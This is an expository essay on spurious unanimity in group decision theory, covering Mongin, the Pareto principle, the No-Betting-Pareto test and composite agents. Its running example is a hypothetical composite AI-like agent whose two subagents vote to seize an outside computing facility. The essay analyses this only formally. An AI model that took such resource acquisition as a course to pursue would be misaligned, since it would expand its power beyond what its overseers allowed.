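# Spurious unanimity: when the members of a composite agent back the same risky acquisition for incompatible reasons

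## Beliefs, tastes and a joint decision to acquire

In the theory of group decisions, spurious unanimity is agreement on which of two options is better among people who disagree about the reasons. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin named it in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and which other scholars cited long before a journal published it in 2015. He asked whether a policy-maker should treat the unanimous preference of citizens as compelling. The same problem can arise among business partners, or within any agent made of parts with separate goals, which is how some writers on AI safety picture a single complex system. In a typical case, every member of a group wants an acquisition with an uncertain result because each expects to be the one who profits.

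Stating the problem exactly takes some decision theory, though not much.

### Gambles and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states and outcomes. A state is one way the world may turn out, and the person choosing has no control over it. An outcome is something she cares about for its own sake. Each option is a gamble, meaning a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. Even a safe option such as staying put is a gamble, one that assigns the same outcome to every state.

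Take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Someone is about to go for a long walk and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. With it she will be dry but encumbered, whatever the weather. Without it she will be wet if it rains, and dry with her hands free if it does not. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that her utilities, the numbers that measure how much she values each outcome, are 5 for dry and encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and free. The expected utility of a gamble is the utility of its outcome in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and summed over all the states:

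- umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- no umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Under expected-utility theory, she should therefore take the umbrella. The expected utility of a gamble f is Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), where P is her probability function, u is her utility function, f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, and the sum runs over all states.

Changing either her probabilities or her utilities can reverse the advice. If she gives rain a probability of only 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for taking it. If she keeps the probability at 0.6 but her utilities are 4, 2 and 8, leaving it comes to 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, although she still ranks the outcomes in the same order. So a utility function has to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

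Lotteries are the usual way to measure strength of preference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale. The zero and the unit of that scale are arbitrary, so two travellers may give identical answers about every lottery even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Adding one person's utilities to another's therefore requires a further assumption.

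The probabilities are also personal. They express degrees of confidence, which can differ from person to person. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, calculated from a probability function and a utility function. Her preferences determine the probability function uniquely and determine the utility function except for its zero and unit. For example, if she can choose whether to win a prize on heads or on tails, her choice will show which side she thinks more likely.

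Separating a person's probability function from her utility function takes a whole pattern of choices. An onlooker who sees only that a walker took her umbrella cannot tell whether she was confident of rain or merely hates getting wet. Expected utility theory allows only probabilities and utilities as grounds for ranking one gamble above another, so Mongin counts them as a person's reasons for a preference. He treats them as a technical version of the everyday distinction between beliefs and desires.

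### Why unanimity looks like enough

Under the Pareto principle, which goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. Economists' weak version covers only cases where every member has a strict preference. Under the strong version, the group should also be indifferent when every member is, and should prefer an option if at least one member strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The weak version is enough here.

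Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reject the unanimity principle for groups whose members have different beliefs, though they write of its "apparently innocent formulation". The principle seems hard to object to at first, because disagreement makes group decisions difficult and here the members agree.

Mongin thinks that much of the appeal of following unanimous preferences comes from related ideas. One is democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens decide unanimously should be done. But people may vote strategically, so a candidate could win every vote even if many voters preferred someone else. Another is welfare, since there is a serious case for choosing an option that leaves everyone better off. But people do not always prefer what is good for them, and a smoker may prefer to go on smoking. Without these ideas, he argues,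 the fact that everyone prefers something is not yet a reason for an observer to favour it. The observer has to look at why they prefer it. Mongin assumes reflective people who can all defend their preferences, and attributes the problem to how their reasons are distributed across the group.

That is a strong claim, since it puts unanimous preferences in doubt even where nothing is uncertain. An economist who believes that people's preferences should simply count will not accept it. A narrower position that assumes much less is enough for the case below. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept the Pareto principle under certainty, or where everyone has the same beliefs. They doubt it only when people have different beliefs about an uncertain matter, and they illustrate the problem with two trades.

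In the first example, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. Alice gives Bob her banana for his apple, and both are better off. In the second example, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if the price is above $100 and Bill will get both otherwise. Each now expects 2/3 × 2, or about $1.33, instead of a sure dollar.

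The bet on oil has the same algebra as the fruit trade, with "dollars if oil is expensive" and "dollars if oil is cheap" in place of apples and bananas. But Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, whereas an onlooker has no reason to talk Alice out of liking apples, because a taste cannot be mistaken. Gayer, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler add a case in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (2013) where the goods and the price stay fixed. A woman sells a ring for $100. If the buyer wants it because he finds it beautiful, the sale raises no concern. If he wants it because he believes it will let him foresee the future, and she would never have sold a ring that could do that, the sale depends on one of them being wrong.

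Gilboa and his co-authors describe two views of probability on which the difference between tastes and beliefs would matter less. On the first, probabilities are objective quantities that rational people can measure, so disagreements like Ann and Bill's disappear as soon as someone points out the error. That may be right for coins, but it is not realistic for wars or market prices, where informed people go on disagreeing and there is no accepted procedure to settle the matter. On the second, a probability is only a term in a mathematical summary of someone's preferences and does not stand for anything like a belief, so the oil bet is exactly as good as the fruit trade.

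They concede that this second view is coherent, but they do not find it useful. New information changes people's probabilities, while economists normally treat tastes as fixed. A person planning to retire to Greenland can sensibly ask a climate expert how warm it will be there in twenty years, but not whether he likes the cold. People also criticise each other's odds as unreasonable, which they seldom do with tastes in fruit. These arguments seem persuasive only if a probability is at least partly a claim about the world. Anyone who rejects that assumption has little reason to distrust a unanimous group, whatever its members believe.

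### One agent or several

The questions raised so far about groups of people also arise for an organisation, a machine or a mind that an observer can describe as either a unified agent or a composite one. A unified agent has one probability function and one utility function, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. A composite agent has members, or subagents, each with its own probability function and utility function, and its choices depend on its members' preferences. The rule here is unanimous consent. The composite gives up what it has for something else only if every member prefers the change, so each member has a veto and the status quo is the default.

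John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) sets out a model of this kind. For example, a committee might be choosing a pizza, where one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. The committee will accept a change from plain cheese to either topping, but once it has one it will not swap it for the other, because one member would veto the swap. An indifferent agent would accept the swap in either direction. No single utility function over toppings describes the committee's behaviour, yet nobody can exploit it by leading it through a circle of trades and charging it for each one. Wentworth argued that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles, and suggested that human beings may be better described as committees than as unified agents.

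He left uncertainty out and called the extension to it "a wide-open problem". Four years later he also changed his mind about part of the argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that the members of such a committee have an incentive to sign contracts with one another, giving up some vetoes in exchange for others, until the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser. But that argument assumes that the members have the same beliefs about which trades will come along. If their beliefs differ, there may be no such contract that they all find attractive, although they may then want to bet with each other. So even on this more optimistic account, a composite agent whose members disagree about the facts need not become unified.

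### The takeover

A composite agent has two members with different final goals. Each controls 100 units of computing capacity and values only the units it controls. Together they can take over an outside facility. Either can veto the plan, in which case each keeps its 100 units.

The result depends on an event E, some fact about the facility that neither member can check beforehand. If E holds, member 1 ends up with 160 units and member 2 with 20. If E does not hold, member 1 ends up with 20 and member 2 with 160. The members make no other deals with each other, before or after.

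| | If E holds | If E does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover: member 1 / member 2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Takeover: member 1 / member 2 | 160 / 20 | 20 / 160 |
| Total after the takeover | 180 | 180 |

The takeover uses up more capacity than it brings in, so the members' combined capacity falls from 200 units to 180 whether or not E holds. E affects only which of them ends up with the larger share.

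Member 1 gives E a probability of 0.8 and member 2 gives it 0.2. Suppose for now that both are risk-neutral, which means that every unit is worth the same to them however many they already have, so that their utility is simply the number of units they control. Member 1 expects to gain 60 units with probability 0.8 and to lose 80 with probability 0.2:

0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 80 = 48 − 16 = 32

Member 2 gives a probability of 0.8 to the state in which it gains, so by the same calculation it also expects to gain 32. Each member compares an expected 132 units with a sure 100 and votes for the takeover.

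The two expectations add up to 264 units, but only 180 will exist. Both members have done the arithmetic correctly, but they have used different probabilities for E. Each has weighted the good result by its own confidence that it will be the one to receive it. When the facts come out, one member will have gained 60 units and the other will have lost 80.

Ann and Bill's bet has the same structure, except that their two dollars only change hands, whereas here 20 units disappear. The smaller total does not by itself show that the takeover is a bad idea, because neither member values the total. Member 1 would gladly see it fall by 20 if its own share rose by 60, and given its beliefs, it is right to vote as it does. Anyone who objects because the total shrinks is relying on a value that neither member holds, and needs to explain where that value comes from.

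Under the Pareto principle, the composite agent should prefer the takeover because both of its members strictly prefer it. But their votes rest on opposite beliefs about E and opposite wishes about who should end up with the capacity. If the members agreed about E, or if each cared about the other's units as much as its own, at least one vote would change. Does their agreement, then, give the composite agent a reason to go ahead?

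## Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin thinks it does not. He contrasts spurious unanimity with "genuine unanimity", where people share the reasons as well as the preference. Only the agreement is spurious, since each person may have good reasons and may have drawn the right conclusion from them.

Taken literally, the definition of spurious unanimity is very wide. Suppose two walkers both have the utilities from the umbrella example, but one puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the other at 0.9. Both take an umbrella for reasons that strictly differ, but this is hardly a problem, because both think rain more likely than not. The argument against unanimity needs reasons that conflict. When Mongin considers limiting the Pareto principle to genuine unanimity, he asks only that people rank events in the same order of probability and outcomes in the same order of utility. *Philippe Mongin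 (1950-2020)*, an obituary by Baccelli and Pivato (2020), also describes the narrower sense, in which two agents agree "for different and contradictory reasons". The takeover fits this sense because member 1 thinks E likely and member 2 thinks it unlikely.

### A bridge and a duel

In Mongin's main example, a poor country, L, has old traditions of handicraft and small-scale farming. Across the river is T, which has grown rich quickly at the expense of its own traditions and environment. An international organisation will build a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree, so the cost is not an issue for them. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in many goods, people and techniques from T, which will put an end to a way of life the group considers backward. Another group loves that way of life. It thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, and expects the bridge only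 to make life a little more convenient for the poor.

Both groups want the bridge, but the traditionalists would oppose it if they shared the modernisers' forecast, and the modernisers would lose their main reason for wanting it if they shared the traditionalists' forecast. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not use this agreement to justify funding the bridge.

Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, retell the story with a bridge between an island and the mainland. Nobody knows which way most of the traffic will go. The islanders hope most of it will leave the island and think it probably will, while the mainlanders hope for and expect the opposite. This version is closer to the takeover, with the direction of the traffic in place of E.

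Gilboa and colleagues, in their 2004 paper, use a duel. Two men have arranged to fight, and either is free to withdraw. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to losing, which means death. If a man thinks he will win with probability p, his expected utility from fighting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

This is above zero only if p is greater than 5/6. So if both men turn up, the probabilities they assign to winning add up to more than 5/3, although only one can win. If they had similar beliefs, at least one would stay at home.

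In the takeover, a member that thinks it will be the winner with probability p expects to gain 60p − 80(1 − p) units, or 140p − 80, which is positive if p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. This threshold is much lower than the duellists' because the members have less to lose compared with what they could gain. Two members who each think they are slightly favoured will agree to the takeover.

The duel may persuade people for the wrong reason. Many readers would object to it even if the two men had the same beliefs and were merely reckless. The takeover is a fairer test of whether the incompatible beliefs are the problem, since losing it costs a member 80 units and nobody dies.

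### How two disagreements cancel

Whether people agree in these examples depends on particular numbers, but Mongin also gives a general construction that needs only two people, two outcomes and an uncertain event. Person 1 prefers outcome c to outcome c′, and person 2 prefers c′ to c. Person 1 thinks an event E is more likely than not, and person 2 thinks it is less likely than not. Gamble a gives c if E occurs and c′ if it does not. Gamble b does the reverse.

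For either person, the expected utility of a minus the expected utility of b works out as

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [u(c) − u(c′)]

Both brackets are positive for person 1 and negative for person 2, so their product is positive for both people. Both therefore prefer a to b, whatever the size of their disagreements. If they disagreed only about E, or only about the outcomes, the product would be positive for one person and negative for the other, and they would prefer different gambles.

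In the takeover, c is the result in which member 1 has 160 units and member 2 has 20, and c′ is the opposite. Gamble a is the takeover, and b is its mirror image, in which member 2 wins if E holds. Member 1 expects (0.8 − 0.2) × (160 − 20) = 84 more units from a than from b. Member 2 expects (0.2 − 0.8) × (20 − 160) more, which is also 84. This shows that both members prefer the takeover to its mirror image, but whether they prefer it to keeping 100 units each depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which determine the 4/7 threshold.

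This construction needs an event that one person thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory such an event always exists if the two people's probability functions differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. This is because Savage's axioms make probability infinitely divisible, so any event with positive probability contains smaller events with any chosen fraction of that probability.

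For example, suppose both people think some event F very likely, with person 1 giving it a probability of 0.9 and person 2 giving it 0.8. Both also believe that a spinner will stop on red 60 per cent of the time, whether or not F occurs. The event "F occurs and the spinner stops on red" then has a probability of 0.54 for person 1 and 0.48 for person 2, so it can take the place of E. Any chance of red between about 55.6 and 62.5 per cent would also work, so there are infinitely many such events. If both people think F unlikely, the same method works on the event that F does not occur, with their roles exchanged.

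This result is about possible gambles and leaves open how often anyone offers them. The remaining disagreement may also be slight, as it is between 0.54 and 0.48. Still, someone who can design a composite agent's options and knows that its members disagree can always find a pair of gambles that the members will rank the same way for opposite reasons.

### The argument and its premises

So far this shows how spurious unanimity comes about, but not that it should count for nothing. Mongin's case for that begins with an observer, who could be a policy-maker or anyone making a moral judgement about what the group should do. He makes three assumptions:

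- The observer needs reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the other one.
- The members' preferences between the options are not, taken by themselves, reasons for the observer.
- The observer may draw on nothing except the members' preferences and the members' reasons for them.

The observer's reasons can therefore come only from the members' reasons, which conflict when unanimity is spurious. To choose between them, the observer would need a principle for deciding whose probabilities or whose utilities to follow, and the assumptions include no such principle. So the observer has no reason to endorse what everyone prefers.

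Requiring a group to give reasons for its decision seems more natural in a court than in a market. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, observes that economists usually regard agreement on an outcome as good enough, whatever people's reasons, while in law and politics it matters a great deal that a group can support its decision with reasons. It is not obvious that a composite agent has an observer who needs reasons, since two votes in favour are enough to start the takeover and nobody else has to be convinced. But anyone who also claims that the takeover is better from the point of view of the composite agent as a whole is making a claim about a ranking, and it is fair to ask what the ranking is based on.

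The assumption that preferences count as reasons seems the easiest to reject. Mongin argues that tastes have little force by themselves. A taste for reading does not entitle someone to more public money for libraries, and he sees no reason why a taste should gain force just because everyone shares it. Similarly, people who all prefer one route for a motorway may not have thought about its effects on the environment.

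These examples show that a preference does not settle what the observer should do, but the argument needs the stronger claim that a preference is no reason at all. Suppose each member's preference counted for something, however little. The members' probabilities and utilities would still conflict, and the observer could not decide between them. But both members would prefer the takeover, and this would be enough to decide in its favour. So an observer who gives even slight weight to preferences can agree with everything Mongin says about the conflict of reasons in L and still support the bridge.

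In practice, anyone planning a bridge would commission a forecast. Mongin leaves this out because he is testing the Pareto principle, which appeals partly because the observer adds nothing of his own. An observer with his own forecast may find a good reason to build the bridge or to refuse, but that reason will not come from the citizens' agreement. Assuming that the observer has no forecast therefore seems a reasonable way to isolate what unanimity contributes, though it would be a bad rule for making decisions.

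It matters how much the observer may infer from the members' reasons. Mongin and Pivato describe a game in which someone draws a card from a well-shuffled pack with a single Joker. Alice and Bob can bet together on a suit card or on the Joker, and will split any winnings equally. Alice then learns privately that the card is not black, and Bob learns privately that it is not red. Each now gives a suit card a probability of 0.96, so both want to bet on one. But the card must be the Joker, since it is neither black nor red.

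Alice and Bob have the same utilities and give the same probabilities to the two events that decide the bets. An observer who checked only this would conclude that their agreement was genuine and would back the losing bet. An observer who also noticed that Alice gives black a probability of zero, and that Bob gives red a probability of zero, could work out the answer. Mongin and Pivato call this situation complementary ignorance, and Mongin makes a similar point with balls drawn from an urn. The example suggests that the members' reasons should include the evidence behind their probabilities. If the members of a composite agent disagree about E because they have seen different evidence, they should share it before they vote. The takeover is a hard case only if they still disagree afterwards.

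### No reason against the gamble either

Even if all three assumptions are right, they do not count against the takeover. Mongin says that spurious unanimity does not commit the observer to the opposite preference, and that the observer's deliberation has no determinate result. Gilboa and colleagues likewise do not argue that the duel should not take place, only that society should not use the two men's agreement to justify it.

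To conclude from this that the composite agent should refuse the takeover, we would need a further assumption, such as an estimate of how likely E really is, a way of weighing member 1's units against member 2's, or a rule that one should keep the status quo unless there is a reason to change it. The composite agent does keep the status quo by default, but two votes in favour override that default, whatever the reasons behind them. The argument therefore doesn't change the agent's decision, only what an onlooker may conclude from it.

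### Agreement without uncertainty

None of the three assumptions involves probability, and Mongin takes his argument to apply even where everyone knows what will happen. In another version of the bridge story, the bridge is certain to destroy L's traditional way of life and to make life more convenient for the poor. One group, the cynics, wants the traditions gone but would prefer that the poor not become better off, because they would then demand a larger role in politics. The other group, the sentimentalists, wants the poor to have more convenience but regrets losing the traditions. If the cynics value the end of the traditions at 3 and the greater convenience at −1, and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and 3, the bridge is worth 2 to each group, so both support it.

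Mongin thinks that the observer should not endorse this preference either. The observer would have to decide for himself whether the two effects are good or bad overall, and the Pareto principle gives him no way to do so. If he favours the bridge, it will be because he agrees with either the cynics or the sentimentalists, whose views are incompatible.

This seems much less convincing than the other cases. When the bridge opens, everything happens as both groups expected, and both are still glad they supported it. After the duel one of the men is dead, and after the takeover one of the members has 20 units and wishes it had used its veto. The fruit trade between Alice and Bob in Gilboa and his co-authors' examples also depends on opposite tastes in much the same way. If the argument implies that unanimity gives an observer no reason to welcome that trade, many people will conclude that one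 of the assumptions is wrong, probably the one about bare preferences. Mongin could reply that the trade is good because it leaves both of them better off, which is a different kind of reason. But then the bridge may be good for the same reason.

He is more convincing on why economists see a difficulty only where there is uncertainty. Uncertainty is the one area where they are used to dividing a preference into more basic parts. Elsewhere they take preferences as given and check only that they are consistent, so they have no parts to compare when two people agree.

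Outcomes are final only by convention, which is also a difficulty for those who accept unanimity about outcomes and doubt it only for gambles. Mongin and Pivato attribute to Matthias Hild, Mathias Risse and others the argument that any outcome, examined more closely, is itself an uncertain prospect. Mongin considers this a powerful criticism. A member that ends up with 160 units of capacity still does not know what it will achieve with them, so whether a choice counts as a gamble depends on where the description stops. The duel still differs from the fruit trade, because one can ask under any description whether the agreement depends on incompatible beliefs. But one cannot assume an agreement is safe just because someone has labelled its results as certain.

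### What counts as a reason

Member 1 and member 2 could each explain their vote by saying "I will probably come out ahead", and described this way, their reasons are the same. Mongin accepts that people's reasons may also agree on other accounts of what reasons are, but in the theory he uses, only probabilities and utilities count.

The objection can still be put in terms of probabilities and utilities. If the outcomes are "I get 160" and "I get 20", instead of a list of what each member gets, then both members have the same utility function and don't disagree about tastes. But they still disagree about how likely E is, and no single probability for E would make both of them 80 per cent sure of getting the 160 units.

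Describing reasons in finer detail makes more difference. In an example from Nehring, two partners would share the profits of an investment equally. It pays back ten times its cost if two independent conditions both hold, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each calculates a 9 per cent chance of success and an expected payback of 90 per cent of the cost, so both vote against investing.

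The members agree about the chance of success and the value of money, so at that level their unanimity is genuine. But they disagree sharply about how likely each of the two conditions for success is. If they averaged their probabilities for each condition, they would get 0.5 for both, which gives a 25 per cent chance of success and a clear case for investing. So questionable unanimity can also lead a composite agent to turn down a risky acquisition, because each member may have a different mistaken objection to it.

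Disagreement about the facts may be worrying even when it makes no difference to the value of a gamble. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), all the experts on a panel value a gamble at 100, but some are certain that one event will occur and others are certain of a different one. Someone relying on the panel might trust it less than a panel that also agreed about the event. Experts who contradict each other with complete certainty may not know much about the subject, and that would be a reason to doubt even what they agree on.

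Mongin also suspected, but did not investigate, that spurious unanimity would occur outside expected-utility theory, in any theory where beliefs and desires can vary independently and there are enough possible gambles. Later work gives this some support. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that the Pareto principle still leads to an impossibility theorem for more general kinds of preference. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) attributes such theorems, for members with imprecise beliefs, to spurious unanimity, and finds that a variant of the principle causes problems even when everyone considers the same set of probability functions possible. So it would probably not help the composite agent much if its members were less precise about E.

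### Beliefs that an observer infers from choices

All this assumes that a member's probabilities represent its beliefs. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) states explicitly that the probabilities and utilities representing someone's preferences must also be that person's own rationale for them. We can at least ask people whether this is so, but it is harder to check for subagents that an observer has identified only because dividing the system that way fits its behaviour, as in Wentworth's pizza committee.

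Savage's method of recovering one probability function from a person's choices assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Mongin mentions this complication and sets it aside. In the takeover, member 1 gives E a probability of 0.8 and values every unit at 1, so the takeover is worth 132 to it.

Now suppose instead that member 1 gives E a probability of 0.5, and that a unit is worth 1.6 to it if E holds and 0.4 if it does not. E might be the fact that the facility has the kind of hardware that member 1's projects need. The takeover is then worth

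0.5 × (1.6 × 160) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 20) = 128 + 4 = 132

The two accounts agree about every possible gamble, because 0.5 × 1.6 is 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2. Keeping 100 units, for example, is worth 100 on either account. We can redescribe Member 2 in the same way, with a probability of 0.5 for E and units that are worth 0.4 if E holds and 1.6 if it does not. The members then assign E the same probability. The takeover gives more capacity to whichever of them can use it better, so it is now a trade between people with different needs, like the exchange of fruit.

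Watching how the members respond to evidence does not show which account is right either. Suppose they see something that is twice as likely if E holds as if it doesn't. On the first account, member 1's odds on E rise from 4:1 to 8:1. On the second, its odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but a unit is still worth four times as much to it if E holds. On both accounts, it will therefore exchange units in the two states at a rate of 8:1 and make the same choices.

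So an observer needs to know more than what the members choose to tell whether their unanimity is spurious. In the Greenland example of Gilboa and colleagues, the future retiree can learn from what the climate expert says, without seeing the expert choose. For a machine, it might help to know whether a member contains a part that makes forecasts, and how accurate those forecasts are when nothing is at stake. In the takeover, the question is settled because a unit is stipulated to be worth the same to each member whether or not E holds. In a real system this would be an assumption, and whether the members are betting or trading would depend on it.

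### Whether consent is enough

Someone could accept all of this and still think the members are entitled to go ahead, because they know what they stand to lose and nobody is forcing them. On this view, their consent can make the takeover legitimate without showing that it is a good idea. Mongin's distinction between a preference and a decision leaves some room for this view. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not one serious enough to call that sovereignty into question.

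Nehring gives two defences of the Pareto principle for groups whose members decide about their own interests. He assumes that everyone knows everyone else's judgements, so the members have nothing left to discuss. The pluralist defence holds that fully rational people with the same information can have different beliefs, so their disagreement is not evidence of a mistake. The liberal defence allows that someone may have made a mistake, but holds that people have a right to make mistakes in matters that concern themselves. On either defence, overruling the members would be paternalistic.

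Both defences apply fairly well to the takeover, but the charge of paternalism is weaker there. Nehring's partners agree that their investment would probably fail, so someone who made them invest would be claiming to know better than both. The members of the composite agent contradict each other about E. An outsider who stopped the takeover could object that they cannot both be likely to win, and would not have to claim to know which of them is mistaken. But if E is in fact likely, member 1 was right and will have lost a good opportunity because its partner was wrong.

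The defences fail when the members are deciding on someone else's behalf. Nehring's example is two trustees who manage a fund for a child heir. Their own preferences about the fund have no weight, and their judgements matter only as information for deciding what is best for the heir. They have no right to make mistakes with someone else's money. If the two members of the composite agent held their capacity in trust for a single owner, it would not matter to the owner which member ended up with the larger share. The owner would have 180 units instead of 200 whether or not E held, so the members' agreement would be no defence.

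## Whether any shared belief could justify the gamble

In their 2014 paper, Gilboa and colleagues turned the outsider's objection, that the two members cannot both be likely to win the takeover, into a formal test. The outsider looks for a single probability function that would make every member want the gamble if they all held it. If there is none, the members agree only because they disagree about the facts. The outsider can apply this test without forecasting E or finding out what the members believe.

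### The definition and two deals

A gamble f No-Betting-Pareto dominates a gamble g if it meets two conditions:

- Every affected member prefers f to g, given its own probabilities and utilities.
- There is a common belief p₀ under which every affected member would still prefer f to g. That is, for every affected member i, the sum of p₀(s) × uᵢ(f(s)) over all states is greater than the sum of p₀(s) × uᵢ(g(s)).

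A member is affected if, in at least one state, it cares which of the two gambles the group took. Nobody has to hold the common belief, and it does not have to be realistic. Since the first condition is unanimity, the test can withdraw approval from gambles that the members want but never recommends one that a member would veto.

Ann and Bill's bet on the price of oil meets the first condition but fails the second. Ann wins a dollar if oil is expensive and loses one if it is cheap, so she gains on average only if the probability of expensive oil is above 1/2, while Bill gains on average only if it is below 1/2.

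The authors contrast this with a start-up, for which Gayer and colleagues work out the numbers. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9, but the million is all she has and she will not risk it. Barry, a risk-neutral venture capitalist, puts the chance at only 0.3 but provides the million in return for half of the profit. He will gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so the deal is worth it to him if the chance of success is above 1/5.5, or about 18 per cent. Agnes has nothing to lose and gains if the chance is above zero. Agnes and Barry disagree by more than Ann and Bill do, but any shared belief above 18 per cent, including Agnes's own or Barry's, would justify the deal for both.

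Gayer and colleagues describe a mother whose two children want to make a trade. She may be unable to tell which child is mistaken, but she can find out whether one of them must be mistaken, by asking them for a single consistent story in which both would gain.

Mongin's general construction always fails this test, because two people with opposite tastes could not both prefer the same gamble if they shared a belief about E. His bridge would pass, even though the two groups want it for opposite reasons, if the modernisers put even a little value on making life more convenient for the poor. They would then still want the bridge if they came to share the traditionalists' forecast of light traffic, since it costs them nothing. So the test rules out only the cases in which people could not have agreed without different beliefs, which are fewer than Mongin's argument rules out.

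### Why no common belief works

A single common belief is enough to show that a gamble passes, but showing that it fails requires ruling out every possible belief. Gilboa and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this manageable.

A weighting assigns the affected members nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The weighted gain in a state is the sum of the members' utility gains in that state, each multiplied by the member's weight. According to the theorem, a common belief that justifies the gamble exists if and only if every weighting gives a positive weighted gain in at least one state.

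Half of this is easy to see. Suppose some weighted average of the members' gains is zero or negative in every state. Then its expected value is also zero or negative under any shared belief. That expected value is the same weighted average of the members' expected gains, so at least one member must expect no gain or a loss, and would not want the gamble.

The other half uses the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. In the game, Row chooses a state and Column chooses a member, and neither sees the other's choice. Column then pays Row that member's gain in that state, or, if the member loses, collects the amount of the loss from Row.

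1. Row may choose a state at random, and the probabilities she uses are a common belief. She is sure of a positive average payment, whichever member Column chooses, exactly when every member expects to gain under that belief. So a suitable common belief exists if and only if Row can guarantee herself a positive average.
2. Column may also choose at random, and the probabilities he uses are a weighting of the members.
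3. By the minimax theorem, the highest average that Row can guarantee herself equals the lowest average to which Column can hold her. So Row can guarantee a positive average unless Column has a weighting that holds her to zero or less.
4. If Row knows Column's weighting, she does best to choose the state where the weighted gain is largest. So Column's weighting holds her to zero or less exactly when it gains in no state.

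The gambles have finitely many outcomes, so even if there are infinitely many states, Row needs only finitely many groups of them.

If each member's gain from the takeover is given a weight of one half, the weighted gain is ½ × 60 − ½ × 80 = −10 whether or not E holds, so no common belief justifies the takeover. The members come closest if they both give E a probability of 1/2, and then each expects to lose 10 units. A more intuitive reading, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is that someone with an equal chance of turning out to be either member would expect to lose 10 units whether or not E held.

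### Two members who win in different states

For the takeover and others like it, there is a shorter rule. Suppose member 1 gains A₁ in utility if E holds and loses B₁ if it does not, while member 2 gains A₂ if E does not hold and loses B₂ if it does. Let p be a common belief about E. Member 1 accepts if p × A₁ is greater than (1 − p) × B₁, which means that the odds on E, p/(1 − p), must be above B₁/A₁. Member 2 accepts if the odds on E are below A₂/B₂. There are odds that satisfy both members only if B₁/A₁ is less than A₂/B₂, or

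A₁ × A₂ > B₁ × B₂

So a common belief exists only if the product of the gains exceeds the product of the losses. In the takeover, the gains give 60 × 60 = 3,600 and the losses give 80 × 80 = 6,400. Member 1 needs P(E) to be above 4/7, and member 2 needs it to be below 3/7. The duel fails by a wider margin, with 1 × 1 against 5 × 5. The oil bet only just fails, because its two products are equal.

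The rule does not require comparing one member's utility with the other's. If we double all of member 1's utilities, both sides of the inequality double and the verdict stays the same. An outsider can therefore object to the takeover without assuming that the composite agent should care about its total capacity.

The rule doesn't mention the members' actual beliefs either. Gilboa and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because beliefs are hard to observe and people may misreport them. They imagine a regulator who reviews mergers, acquisitions and financial swaps. She would assign each party a standard utility function, more risk-averse for a pension fund than for a hedge fund, and ask the parties to name one belief under which none of them loses. Gayer and colleagues add that a computer can check the second condition efficiently, even with many members and many states.

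But the observer needs to know the utilities, and choices alone may not reveal them. If the takeover is redescribed so that a unit is worth 1.6 to a member that wins and 0.4 to one that loses, each member's gain is 1.6 × 60 = 96 and its loss is 0.4 × 80 = 32. The takeover then passes the test easily, because 96 × 96 is much larger than 32 × 32. So two observers who have seen the same behaviour could apply the test correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

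### Pure bets and the bookmaker

Gilboa and colleagues define a bet as an exchange that everyone involved wants, that does not raise their total holdings in any state, and that starts from a position where each person's holdings are the same in every state. They assume that there is one good, that each person wants more of it for herself, and that nobody likes risk for its own sake. These conditions rule out differences in taste, new wealth and the sharing of existing risk as motives, which leaves only differences in belief.

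Their Proposition 2 is that a bet never passes the test. Suppose everyone wanted the bet under some common belief. Since nobody likes risk, each person would have to expect to end up with more of the good than she has now. Their expected total would then be greater than their current total. But a bet does not raise the total in any state, so the expected total cannot rise under any belief.

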